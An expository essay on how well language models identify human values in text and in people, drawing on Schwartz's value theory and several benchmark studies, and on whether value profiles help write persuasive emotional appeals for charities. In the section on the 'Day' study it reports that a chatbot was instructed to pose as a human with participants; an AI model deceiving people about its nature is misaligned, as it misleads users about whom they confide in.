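# Whether AI Systems Can Recognise Human Values, and What This Means for Emotional Appeals

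## Values, emotions and emotional appeals

Value recognition is the task of correctly naming what matters to a person, either from a single text or from everything one knows about them. People do this all the time, and fundraisers, advertisers and politicians do it for a living. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn from text to produce text, and they now do a version of it. How well they do it and whether it helps them write messages that move people are separate questions. Both draw on older work in the psychology of values, the psychology of emotion, and rhetoric, the study of persuasive speech.

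Suppose Mara, a nurse, tells a chatbot that she turned down a promotion in another city because her father is ill. Some weeks later, a hospice charity uses an AI system to write her a letter asking for a monthly donation, and the system has access to her remark.

### What a value is

The most widely used definition of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defined them as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a life. "Transsituational" means that a value applies across different situations. Honesty can matter to someone at the office, on the football pitch and with strangers on a train, whereas a liking for blue ties (Schwartz's own example of something that is not a value) concerns only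 ties. Values also vary in importance from person to person. Nearly everyone wants both security and independence, and people differ mainly in which they put first.

Four neighbouring notions are easy to confuse with values. A preference is a choice of one option over another in a given situation: Mara preferred staying to moving. Several values may stand behind one preference, and the same value may show up in quite different preferences next year. A belief concerns what is true, for example that her father will need help this winter. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, a study of what a chatbot can tell about its users, draw the line in much this way: values are what someone deems important, beliefs what someone views as true. (Schwartz complicates matters by calling values beliefs as well, but he means beliefs about what is desirable, bound up with feeling. If Mara's forecast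 about the winter turned out wrong, she would correct it and go on caring about her father.)

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as Mara's view of charities that ask for monthly payments. Several values can shape one attitude. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* analysed answers from more than 35,000 Europeans on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and people who gave more weight to universalism or hedonism tended to agree more. An emotion is a passing episode, such as Mara's fear when the hospital telephones, whereas her concern for her father continues even while she is asleep.

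### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his list from three things that any human society has to manage: the needs of bodies, the coordination of people who deal with each other, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, answers to the fact that people cannot live together if everyone acts on every harmful impulse. In the order of the circle, with the last value adjoining the first, the ten are:

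| Value | What the person is after | Specific values that belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Freedom, creativity, curiosity |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success that shows one's competence to others | Ambition, capability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
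| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Family security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Politeness, honouring parents and elders |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Humility, devoutness |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Loyalty, responsibility, helpfulness |
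| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Social justice, equality |

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, and benevolence and universalism both concern interests beyond one's own. Conformity and tradition are so close that Schwartz puts them in a single wedge, with tradition on the outside. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking success for oneself is likely to obstruct helping people who need one's time, which is roughly Mara's predicament. Two axes summarise the pattern. The first runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the second from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

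Schwartz describes the ten values as convenient divisions of a continuum, and Schwartz (2012) later divided it more finely into nineteen. This matters when grading an AI system's answers, because mistaking benevolence for the neighbouring value of universalism is a much smaller error than mistaking it for power.

The evidence for the circle is fairly good. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, cites analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries (64,271 respondents) that support both the ten values and their arrangement. Most of those samples consisted of schoolteachers and university students, so they provide less evidence about people with little schooling, for whom Schwartz designed a simpler instrument.

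That instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a set of short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich and wants expensive things. For each portrait, respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "very much like me" (6 points) to "not like me at all" (1 point). The portraits describe what a person wants without identifying values as the topic. The questionnaire comes in several lengths. Schwartz estimated that the 21-item version he proposed for the European Social Survey, a cross-national opinion survey, would take five or six minutes. Yun and colleagues used a 57-item version, with three items for each of the nineteen values.

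Some people tick high boxes for nearly everyone, so the raw points need a correction. One simple method subtracts a person's average over the whole questionnaire from the average for each value:

centred score = mean of the items for that value − mean of all items

If Mara averages 5.5 on benevolence and 4.5 overall, her benevolence score is +1.0. A colleague who averages 5.5 on every value, including benevolence, scores 0 on benevolence. A person's list of these scores is their value profile. It records priorities because trade-offs between competing values guide choices.

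Schwartz answers the concern that people merely profess these values with studies that link their scores to conduct, including voting, consumer purchases and doctors' choice of specialty. Measurement error is harder to dismiss. Israeli students completed both the portraits and Schwartz's older survey, which asks people directly to rate values as guiding principles. The two scores for the same value correlated at 0.67 for security but only 0.44 for conformity (1 would be perfect agreement). If a language model's guess about Mara disagrees with her questionnaire, error in the questionnaire may be part of the reason.

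Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, starts from moral judgement instead of from goals in general. Its five usual foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later candidate for a sixth. These cover what people find right or wrong but leave out most of what they want for themselves. Mara's refusal of the job would count as care, or perhaps loyalty, but the promotion she gave up, which Schwartz would class as achievement, would not fit any of the foundations. Sanctity, conversely, has no single counterpart among Schwartz's ten values. The narrower list suits research on political argument, where moral disagreement is the subject, but it would give an incomplete description of a whole person.

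### Why values bear on emotion

Schwartz lists a link to emotion first among the defining features of values. He observes that people who value independence become aroused when something threatens it, despair when they cannot protect it, and are happy when they can express it. According to Schwartz (2022), people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions unless a choice brings two cherished values into conflict, as when someone with a sick parent is offered a job in another city.

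According to appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed from the 1960s onwards, people feel an emotion after judging an event against what they care about. They judge, often instantly and without words, whether the event matters to them, whether it helps or harms, who is responsible, and whether they can do anything about it. If her father's illness worsens, Mara may feel fear while the outcome is open, sadness once nothing more will help, and anger if a careless doctor is to blame. A stranger who reads the same medical report will probably feel little.

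A persuader therefore needs more than a value profile. Knowing what Mara values gives some reason to expect that news about her father will move her, but which emotion she feels will depend on how she judges the rest of the situation.

### Emotional appeals

An emotional appeal is a message meant to change a belief or an action by arousing an emotion. The classic analysis is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion in a speech: the speaker's character (*ethos*), the argument (*logos*) and the hearer's emotional state (*pathos*). *Pathos* works because people judge differently in different emotional states. An offence that looks serious to an angry juror looks small or non-existent to one who feels friendly towards the accused.

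Aristotle's method for arousing an emotion begins with defining it. He defines anger as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight against oneself or someone close. A speaker who wants to make an audience angry must therefore put them in a frame of mind in which people get angry, show them someone who deserves their anger, and give them grounds for it. If they come to think that such a slight has occurred, they will probably become angry. This method is consistent with Arnold's and Lazarus's accounts of emotion, since it works by changing what people believe.

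Yet Aristotle opens the same book by attacking earlier handbooks of rhetoric for teaching speakers to stir up pity and anger "outside the subject". He compares working on a juror's feelings to bending a yardstick before using it. Scholars have argued for more than a century over whether he contradicts himself. One plausible reconciliation is that he objected to stock emotional appeals unrelated to the case, but not to emotions that the facts of the case support.

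CNRS's *PATHOS 1*, an entry on classical rhetoric, takes a less favourable view of *pathos*, describing persuasion in this tradition as "pressure and control exerted on the audience". In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, the philosopher Jamie Dow (2019) defends the more favourable view. He maintains that persuasion should give people grounds that help to justify the conclusion, and that it need not be dispassionate. Both claims can be true, he argues, if an emotion can serve as a step in an inference.

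Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights in Akron, Ohio. Truth told her audience that she had ploughed, reaped, chopped and mowed, and could do as much work as any man. In Dow's reconstruction, these facts lead listeners to admire what women contribute. That admiration supports indignation that women get so much less than men despite these contributions, and the indignation supports the conclusion that nobody should oppose women's suffrage. Each emotion is a conclusion from what came before and a premise for what comes next. For this to count as good reasoning, the premises must justify the conclusion, and listeners must accept it because they think the premises are true or likely, not because they merely imagine an injustice.

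The emotion adds no evidence. Dow borrows an example from Michael Brady, in which a bull's sharp horns and rapid approach are reasons to think it dangerous, but fearing it is not a further reason. So the indignation in Akron was exactly as well founded as the facts about women's work and treatment. This seems right, and it answers the charge that arousing emotion must bypass reason. It does not show that real audiences usually reason this way, which Dow concedes is an empirical question. His argument is also about getting people to believe something, while a charity must also get them to give money.

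A truthful letter might tell Mara that the hospice turned families away last winter because it could not pay enough nurses. That gives her a reason for compassion, and her compassion is relevant to whether she should give. A photograph of an actor posing as a dying patient might arouse just as much compassion without giving her a reason for it. Whether the photograph would also be manipulation (influence that is wrongful in how it works on her) depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

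### From Mara's remark to a donation

The remark can lead to a donation through Mara's values only if the system correctly names the value that the remark expresses and Mara holds that value. The system must then choose something to show her that bears on that value, the letter must arouse a suitable emotion, and the emotion must lead her to donate.

Mara's sentence is hard to match to a single value because it touches on three of Schwartz's. He lists loyalty and responsibility under benevolence, honouring one's parents under conformity, and family security under security. A system that identifies only conformity may write to her about what people expect of a good daughter, when a letter about care would have suited her better.

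The system may also name the expressed value correctly and still be wrong about Mara. Perhaps she never wanted the promotion and gave the reason that nobody would question. Schwartz similarly warns against inferring values from single opinions, because a person who ranks free speech as the country's most important goal may be a tolerant intellectual or a member of an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

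Even if Mara does value benevolence, a letter about unknown patients could easily fail to move her. Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people one is often in contact with, and treats concern for strangers as part of universalism, a neighbouring value on his circle. Mara's concern is for her father. A letter about fathers would be closer to that concern, but it might arouse the wrong emotion. She may not be ready to think of her father as dying, in which case even a gentle description of a last week in a hospice could frighten her, and she may put the letter away. Even if she feels real compassion, she may have no money to spare for a monthly donation, having just turned down a higher salary.

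A successful appeal is poor evidence that the system recognised the recipient's values, just as an accurate profile is poor evidence that an appeal will succeed. Mara might donate even if the system had misread her completely, because she once worked at that hospice or because the letter would have moved almost anyone. Experimenters therefore have to test separately whether the system recognises values and whether its appeals succeed.

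How often do language models identify the same value in a text as human readers do? How much of what a person values can anyone, human or machine, work out from what they happen to mention? If a model describes Mara correctly, does it understand what her father means to her, or in any sense share her concern, and would either change the letter? Can a model write a letter that moves people at all? Would knowing about Mara make the letter stronger than one sent to everybody? If it did, would the charity have wronged her?

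## Naming the value expressed in a text

In the simplest test of value recognition, a system receives a single text and a fixed list of values, and must identify which of those values the text expresses. Researchers score its answer against labels that human readers gave the same text. Because these labels reflect what readers find in the words, the test covers only expressed values.

*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a series of yes-or-no decisions. Given a text and a list of values, each with a written definition, the system labels each value 1 if the text appeals to it and 0 if the text has no clear connection with it. A text can therefore have several values labelled 1, or none. Other researchers allow only one value per text, which makes scoring simpler but forces a choice when two values fit equally well.

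Scoring several labels takes some care. Suppose that annotators with a list of twenty values gave Mara's remark two labels, benevolence and conformity, and that a system answered benevolence, security and achievement. The system got 17 of its twenty yes-or-no decisions right, an accuracy of 85%, although only one of its three labels was correct. A system that returned no labels at all would have reached 90%. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a value out:

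precision = correct labels ÷ labels given = 1/3

recall = correct labels ÷ labels the annotators gave = 1/2

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.40

A perfect system scores 1.

### From ValueEval to language models

The best-known test of this kind is ValueEval, a public competition held in 2023. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes its 9,324 arguments, each made up of a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise. Three crowdworkers checked every argument for 54 specific values, such as being just, which the organisers grouped into 20 categories adapted from Schwartz. One argument opposes ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Its labels are societal security and universalism.

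The same group had published a smaller collection a year earlier, but 95% of its arguments came from the United States. The larger one added comments from an online consultation on the future of Europe, sayings from an Islamic religious text and arguments from *The New York Times*.

The winning entry in 2023 combined several copies of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and reached an F1 score of 0.56. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, a single model of the same generation, on the same data, and it reached 0.41. They also tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, without training it on the task. It scored between 0.52 and 0.58 depending on the prompt, about the same as the 2023 winner.

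When given the definitions of all twenty categories at once, GPT-4o tended to pick values near the beginning or end of the long prompt. Asking about each value separately avoided this bias, but the model then answered yes too often, more than 60% of the time. Telling it to reason before answering reduced this to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues' method, EAVIT, shortens the list of possible values before passing it to GPT-4o. They first trained a smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to name the values in a text and explain each choice. EAVIT runs this model five times on each new text, accepts the values that appear in all five answers, and discards those that appear in none. GPT-4o decides on the rest, about three per text on average, using a prompt that defines only those values. This raised F1 to 0.69 and cut the GPT-4o prompts to about a fifth of their length.

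GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are best treated as historical. Even a score of 0.69 leaves many mistakes. If precision and recall were equal, nearly a third of the labels given would be wrong and nearly a third of the correct labels would be missing.

### Which values the models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) examined which values models mix up and how far apart those values lie on Schwartz's circle, neither of which an F1 score shows. Each model ranked the three of Schwartz's ten values that best fitted a text, and its first choice counted as its answer.

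The researchers started with 70,649 Russian texts, mostly on sensitive topics or taken from messages that an earlier project had classed as inappropriate. ValueLlama, a model built to label values, labelled each text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then independently labelled 43,165 of them. The two models agreed on 14,516, and from these the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, 1,000 in all. For example, a text about how people have to study and gain knowledge on their own is labelled self-direction. Two human annotators from a team of twelve then independently chose the most prominent value in each text.

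Chetvergov and colleagues ran 21 models but left Phi-3-Medium out of the main analysis because it gave a usable answer for only 57.7% of the texts. The other 20 put the reference label first in 68.3% of cases (accuracy) and among their three choices in 89.2% (top-three accuracy). Random guessing would give 10% and 30%. Google's Gemma-4-26B was the most accurate, at 85.9%, ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at 80.6%.

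The errors were far from random. These are four of the eight confusions that recurred reliably across the models:

| Reference label | Label given instead | Share of texts with that reference label | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

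All four involve neighbours on Schwartz's circle. In 50.9% of all errors, the model chose a neighbour of the right value. Some of these errors could occur because a model overuses certain labels, so Chetvergov and colleagues reshuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors, keeping the total for each label fixed. After reshuffling, neighbours made up only 24.4% of errors. When a model's wrong first choice was a neighbour, it ranked the right value second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors.

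Neighbouring values share a motive, so the same words often fit both. A text about obeying a rule usually mentions the danger the rule prevents, so a model can easily choose security instead of conformity. Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models mistook concern for everyone for care between individuals, and so chose benevolence instead of universalism.

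A shared motive does not explain why this error runs almost entirely in one direction, but the wording of the test may partly explain it. The annotators had a guide with definitions and examples, while the models were given only the names of the values. In everyday English, benevolence includes kindness to strangers, which Schwartz's narrower sense leaves out. A model using the everyday meaning would label a plea on behalf of strangers as benevolence and would rarely make the opposite mistake. Chetvergov and colleagues accept that adding definitions could change the pattern, which would be easy to test.

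Suppose a supporter writes to a hospice charity that every dying patient should have a bed, whatever they can pay. The supporter is expressing universalism, but a system that reads the message as benevolence might answer with a story about one devoted nurse. The story could be touching without addressing the supporter's complaint about fairness.

Individual models also differ greatly in the mistakes they make. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common confusions relatively rarely. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse mistake on 66% of the stimulation texts. Models from the same family made hardly more similar errors than unrelated models did. Anyone using a model for this purpose therefore has to test that particular model.

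The errors also do not cancel out over many texts. Overall, the models' answers overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A charity that sorted thousands of messages this way would conclude that its supporters are slightly more open to change than they really are.

The 68.3% probably overstates how well these models would recognise values in ordinary remarks. The set included only texts on which two other models had already agreed, which excluded about two thirds of the texts both had labelled and left unusually clear ones. All the texts were in Russian, and the models had to give each one a single label, even if it expressed two values at once. However, the models whose scores Chetvergov and colleagues discuss by name are fairly small and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The largest commercial systems may well do better,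 particularly with definitions in the prompt.

### How far people agree

Whether 68.3% is a good result depends partly on how well people do. The two annotators chose the same label for 62.4% of the texts. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. With ten labels used about equally often, two people choosing at random would agree 10% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

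κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.624 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.58

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was a little over halfway between the two, which researchers usually call moderate.

The human figure comparable to a model's 68.3% agreement with the reference label is 78.1%, the rate at which individual annotators chose that label. The average model scored below 78.1%, and Gemma-4-26B scored above it. The 62.4% figure measures how often two people agree with each other, so it is not a ceiling on how often a model can match the reference label.

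Gemma's lead over the annotators is weak evidence that it identifies values better than they do, because language models produced the reference labels. Gemma, a third model, may match those labels partly because it learned from similar text and has similar tendencies. In the human check, at least one annotator supported the reference label for 95% of the texts, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

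On the 611 texts for which both annotators independently chose the reference label, the average model's accuracy rose only to 70.6%. Two labelling models had also agreed on these texts. If the models' errors were mainly due to ambiguous texts, accuracy should have risen sharply on this set, so ambiguity explains little of the average model's error rate.

Why the people disagreed is less clear. They may simply have made mistakes, or some texts may have no single most prominent value, in which case both annotators could be right. The published figures allow a rough check. If a minority of very ambiguous texts caused the disagreement, the two annotators would tend to depart from the reference label on the same texts. Two annotators who each match the label 78.1% of the time, independently of each other, would both match it on 61.0% of texts (0.781 × 0.781). The actual figure was 61.1%. The disagreement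 therefore seems to be spread over the whole set, as it would be if annotators made occasional mistakes, or if nearly every text had a faint second meaning that some readers noticed. The selection of clear texts had probably already removed the most ambiguous ones.

### Disagreement as interpretation

ValueEval's arguments were not selected for clarity of values in this way. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) uses them to argue that much of the disagreement between annotators is legitimate. One argument supports a multi-party political system because it would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". An annotator called Alice in the paper linked this to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity. Another, Bob, chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because several parties can solve problems more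 effectively than one. A majority vote would discard one of these readings, though neither looks like a mistake.

They then tested whether disagreement can be predicted from the argument alone. For each of eight common values, they trained models to flag arguments on which four annotators were not unanimous. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and checking whether the predictions differed reached at most 0.36. So carelessness alone cannot explain the disagreement, and something in the arguments themselves contributes to it.

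This does not show that the disagreement is legitimate, because people also make predictable mistakes. For example, they get long sums wrong more often than short ones, though long sums still have only one correct answer. Evidence that each person reads texts in their own consistent way would help show that the disagreement comes from interpretation.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence of that kind. Five annotators labelled 50 comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their views on local energy policy. The annotators agreed moderately on the topic of a comment (kappa = 0.51) but hardly at all on its values (kappa = 0.014), which they chose from twenty categories.

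The researchers then asked a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict the value labels that each annotator would give. Given only the comment, it averaged an F1 score of 0.22. The average rose to about 0.35 when the prompt also described the sentiment, emotions, argument and topic that the annotator had found in that comment and nine similar ones. Random errors in naming values should not be predictable from how someone reads emotions and arguments, so the gain suggests that the annotators interpreted comments in consistent ways. But the descriptions may also have helped simply by telling the model more about the comments. The study, with five people and 50 comments, is too small to determine how much each explanation contributed.

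A kappa near zero should also worry people who value disagreement as a source of different perspectives. If readers agree no more often than chance, a value label depends largely on the reader and hardly at all on the text. Most other results are less extreme, probably in large part because the studies were designed differently. Agreement was 0.58 for clear texts with ten options, but close to zero for everyday comments with twenty categories.

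Allowing several labels does not solve the problem. In *STONIC* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues had three annotators judge 200 answers written by language models. For each of the ten values, the annotators decided whether the answer supported it, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction or left it out. They agreed on whether a value was present 73.8% of the time, which is higher than the 62.4% for the Russian texts, but kappa was only 0.415. Most values are absent from most answers, so annotators who often say "absent" would agree about 55% of the time by chance. Kappa for the full four-way judgement was similar, at 0.403.

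The automatic scorers in that study also had trouble with individual answers. ValueLlama, which had helped to set the labels for the Russian texts, found no value in 46.9% of the models' answers, and it named the same leading value as another classifier only 31.3% of the time. Averages over thousands of answers were much more stable. They might help a sociologist describe a population, but they are of little use to someone writing to Mara, who has made only one remark.

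Another response to disagreement is to allow more than one right label. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that might bear on each of 31,000 everyday situations, and note whether each one supported or opposed the action. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, the friend's well-being supports the lie and honesty opposes it. The full collection has 218,000 entries. Three people checked a tenth of them, and all three approved 91% of those. They could also add anything that was missing, and did so 0.35% of the time.

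These figures look far better than a kappa of 0.4 or 0.58, but they come from an easier task. The checkers judged whether a suggested value and its explanation made sense. Most people shown "honesty" beside a story about lying will agree that honesty matters there, but they might have listed quite different values if asked to name them without a suggestion. High approval shows that language models can propose values people find reasonable, but not that a model will pick the one a particular reader would have named. The difference matters to a fundraiser who has room for only one theme.

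### Mara's remark, labelled three ways

An annotator who can give Mara's remark only one label has good reason to choose benevolence, because Mara put her father's welfare ahead of a better job. With that label, a model that ranked conformity first and benevolence second would be wrong under the Russian study's accuracy measure but right under its top-three accuracy measure.

An annotator following ValueEval's instructions could list all three values the remark touches on (benevolence, conformity and security), since Mara did not say which mattered most.

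STONIC's four-way scheme also captures achievement, which both of these labellings leave out. Benevolence is supported, while the promotion brings in achievement. For achievement, "mentioned without a clear direction" fits better than "opposed", because people decline things they badly want, and Mara may have mentioned the promotion precisely because giving it up hurt.

Each label is defensible, and the choice between them affects the letter. A system that considered the promotion could praise Mara for the sacrifice, but it could not tell from her sentence alone whether she would welcome that from a stranger.

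## From what a person says to what the person values

Suppose the system classifies Mara's remark as expressing benevolence. The charity still needs to know whether benevolence matters to Mara, because the values expressed in someone's words often differ from the values that person holds. A press officer can write a stirring statement about nature for a mining company without caring about it. A man who would give up almost anything for his children may talk to a chatbot about football for weeks without mentioning them.

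The step from talk to held values rests on five premises:

1. What people say carries signs of what they value.
2. The value that readers find in a remark is one that people who would make the remark tend to hold.
3. What someone talks about is a fair sample of what matters to them.
4. People's own answers to a values questionnaire are a sound standard for checking the result.
5. One account of a person's values explains their words and acts better than any rival account.

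If a person's remarks give no signs of their values, or give misleading ones, the profile will be wrong. If the questionnaire is unsound, nobody will be able to tell whether the profile is right. And if several accounts fit a person equally well, there may be no single right profile.

### A month of talk with Day

Yun and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation reveals the values a person holds. They used their own networks to recruit 20 people in their twenties. Each participant chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to act like a close friend and pose as a human. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days, though one person finished in a week and another took more than seven weeks.

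The researchers wanted everyday talk, so Day's basic instructions did not mention values. But the researchers did steer the chats a little by having another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, review the earlier ones before each session and write a plan for Day. One version of Gemini's instructions asked for the person's motivations, fears and values, and another asked for parts of their life that had not yet come up. These chats may therefore be more revealing than most.

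Participants also completed the 57-item portrait questionnaire. Gemini, not Claude, then answered the same items on each person's behalf. For each item, it was given the conversation history and had to give a reply in the person's voice, a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and the supporting passages.

Gemini's score matched the person's own on 30.1% of the ratings and fell within one point of it on 63.6%. For whole values, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation). Both models date from 2025, so a newer system might infer people's values more accurately from the same chats.

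### How much of that is chance

Two people who each pick a number from one to six at random will match 16.7% of the time, because 6 of the 36 possible pairs are identical. Another ten pairs are one point apart, so the two people will be within a point of each other 44.4% of the time. Gemini clearly beat both figures.

But people don't answer values questionnaires at random. Few say that caring for those close to them is "not like me at all", so answers cluster in the upper part of the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that people choose the scores 1 to 6 with frequencies of 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 15%. Two unrelated sets of answers with those frequencies would match 21% of the time and fall within one point 56.5% of the time. With these invented frequencies, a program that answered 5 to everything without reading any chats would do about as well as Gemini, getting 30% of answers exactly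 right and 70% within one point.

Quadratic weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues also calculated, is a better measure. Like ordinary kappa it corrects for chance agreement, but it also counts a miss of three points as nine times as bad as a miss of one. A selection of the nineteen values shows how far it can depart from the simpler percentage:

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
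| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The average over all nineteen comes to 0.25. (The percentages for single values are all multiples of 1/63, which fits 21 people answering three items per value, although the study had 20 participants. One extra person would change little.)

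For self-direction of thought, Gemini came within a point three times out of four, yet its kappa was practically zero. This is probably because nearly everyone in this young, educated group wants to form their own opinions, so a high guess is usually close but doesn't distinguish one person from another. The correlation of 0.58 may overstate Gemini's ability for a similar reason. Most people rank benevolence above power, so a model that gave everybody the same typical profile would also get a positive correlation across values.

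Gemini also tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power. Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar lean towards openness to change when other models labelled single Russian texts.

### Answers in the person's own voice

A different part of the study gives better evidence that chats reveal something about individuals. Each participant saw five questions. Two were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom. The other three were ones the participant had earlier said they would ask a possible friend. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, wrote four answers to each question. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how it was produced.

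The answers came from four "personas". One drew on the person's chats, another only on their nineteen questionnaire scores, and a third on random scores. The fourth had instructions to contradict the person.

| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall, rescaled to 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
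| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The random persona is a useful baseline because it shows how people rate a pleasant answer that isn't based on anything about them. Some gave it middling ratings because its answers were nice, or general enough to fit anyone. The chat persona scored more than a point higher on every kind of question, so the chats must have contained something specific to the person.

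It is less clear that this something was values. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the rating combined an answer's content with its style. The chat persona mentioned national parks and a fear of heights with one participant and repeated another's exact phrasing. Such details can make an answer feel right whatever values it expresses. The questionnaire persona had no such material and still came within four percentage points of the chat persona overall, so in this test a month of chat added little to the nineteen numbers from the questionnaire.

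Participants were still impressed, rating the accuracy of a map of their topics and feelings at 3.95 out of 5 on average. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI systems can understand human values and 7 that AI systems can have them, while 17 worried about companies building value profiles. These answers show how convinced participants were but don't measure Gemini's accuracy.

### Who agrees with a remark

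Chats can carry signs of a person's values even if readers misread them. A text expressing benevolence would naturally be expected to appeal most to people who value benevolence. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with texts from two older collections, ValueNet (labelled by human annotators) and FULCRA (labelled by an automated method). People rated how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and the researchers compared these ratings with the raters' measured values. If a benevolence label is a guide to the values people hold, those with higher benevolence scores should identify more with the text.

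Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts behaved as their labels implied.

These shares come from a check of only a sample of texts. If the sample was twenty texts, 5% is one text and 10% is two, and the true shares could plausibly be as high as a quarter and just under a third. Even then, most of the labels would fail, though fewer than the reported figures imply.

Noise in the ratings could also have caused the check of the older labels to reject correct ones. For their own, larger collection, Han and colleagues used an average of 46 raters per text and accepted a link between a text and a value if the correlation was statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. They considered 46 raters enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. By the usual formula, an 80% chance requires about 85 raters, and 46 raters give a chance of roughly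 50%. If the check of the older labels used a similar number of raters and a similar threshold, it would have rejected about half of the labels whose true correlation was 0.3.

Chance can create false links as well as hide real ones. The new collection has 520 replies to questions people had asked chatbots, forums and an advice column. Comparing each reply with ten values gives 5,200 correlations, of which 549 were statistically significant. About 260 would be significant by chance if there were no real links.

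One reply tells a lonely person to reach out to family, old friends or colleagues. Most annotators would probably label this as benevolence, but raters who put more weight on benevolence found the reply less like their own thoughts (a correlation of −0.34), while those who put more weight on achievement found it more like theirs (0.49). Ambitious people may like practical advice, but the result could also be chance. With 46 raters per reply, about three of the 5,200 correlations would be as strong as 0.49 by luck alone.

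A label can correctly name the value a text expresses and still be useless for distinguishing people by how strongly they hold that value. "Nobody should kick a dog" expresses concern for other creatures, but nearly everybody agrees with it, so agreement does not identify those who care most about animals. Han and colleagues think that the failed labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes, but the evidence does not quite support that. The annotators may have named the expressed value correctly, though it would be a mistake to use that label to measure the values of anyone who agrees with the text.

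The same difficulty arises when a model is asked to write text that targets a particular value. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for such replies, only 11.25% matched the intended value. A charity that asks for a letter expressing benevolence may therefore get one that benevolent people like no more than anyone else does.

Mara's remark is better evidence of what she values than a nod of agreement would be. If it is true, she made a choice that lost her a promotion, and people seldom give up that much to express a value they don't hold.

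### What people leave out

Before the study, Yun and colleagues asked their participants whether reading all of a stranger's private messages would mean knowing that person well. Eight said yes, four said no, and eight thought it would show part of the person. One doubter described wearing a "social mask" in messages. A historian who reads dead people's letters said that this way one can come close to understanding someone, but never fully.

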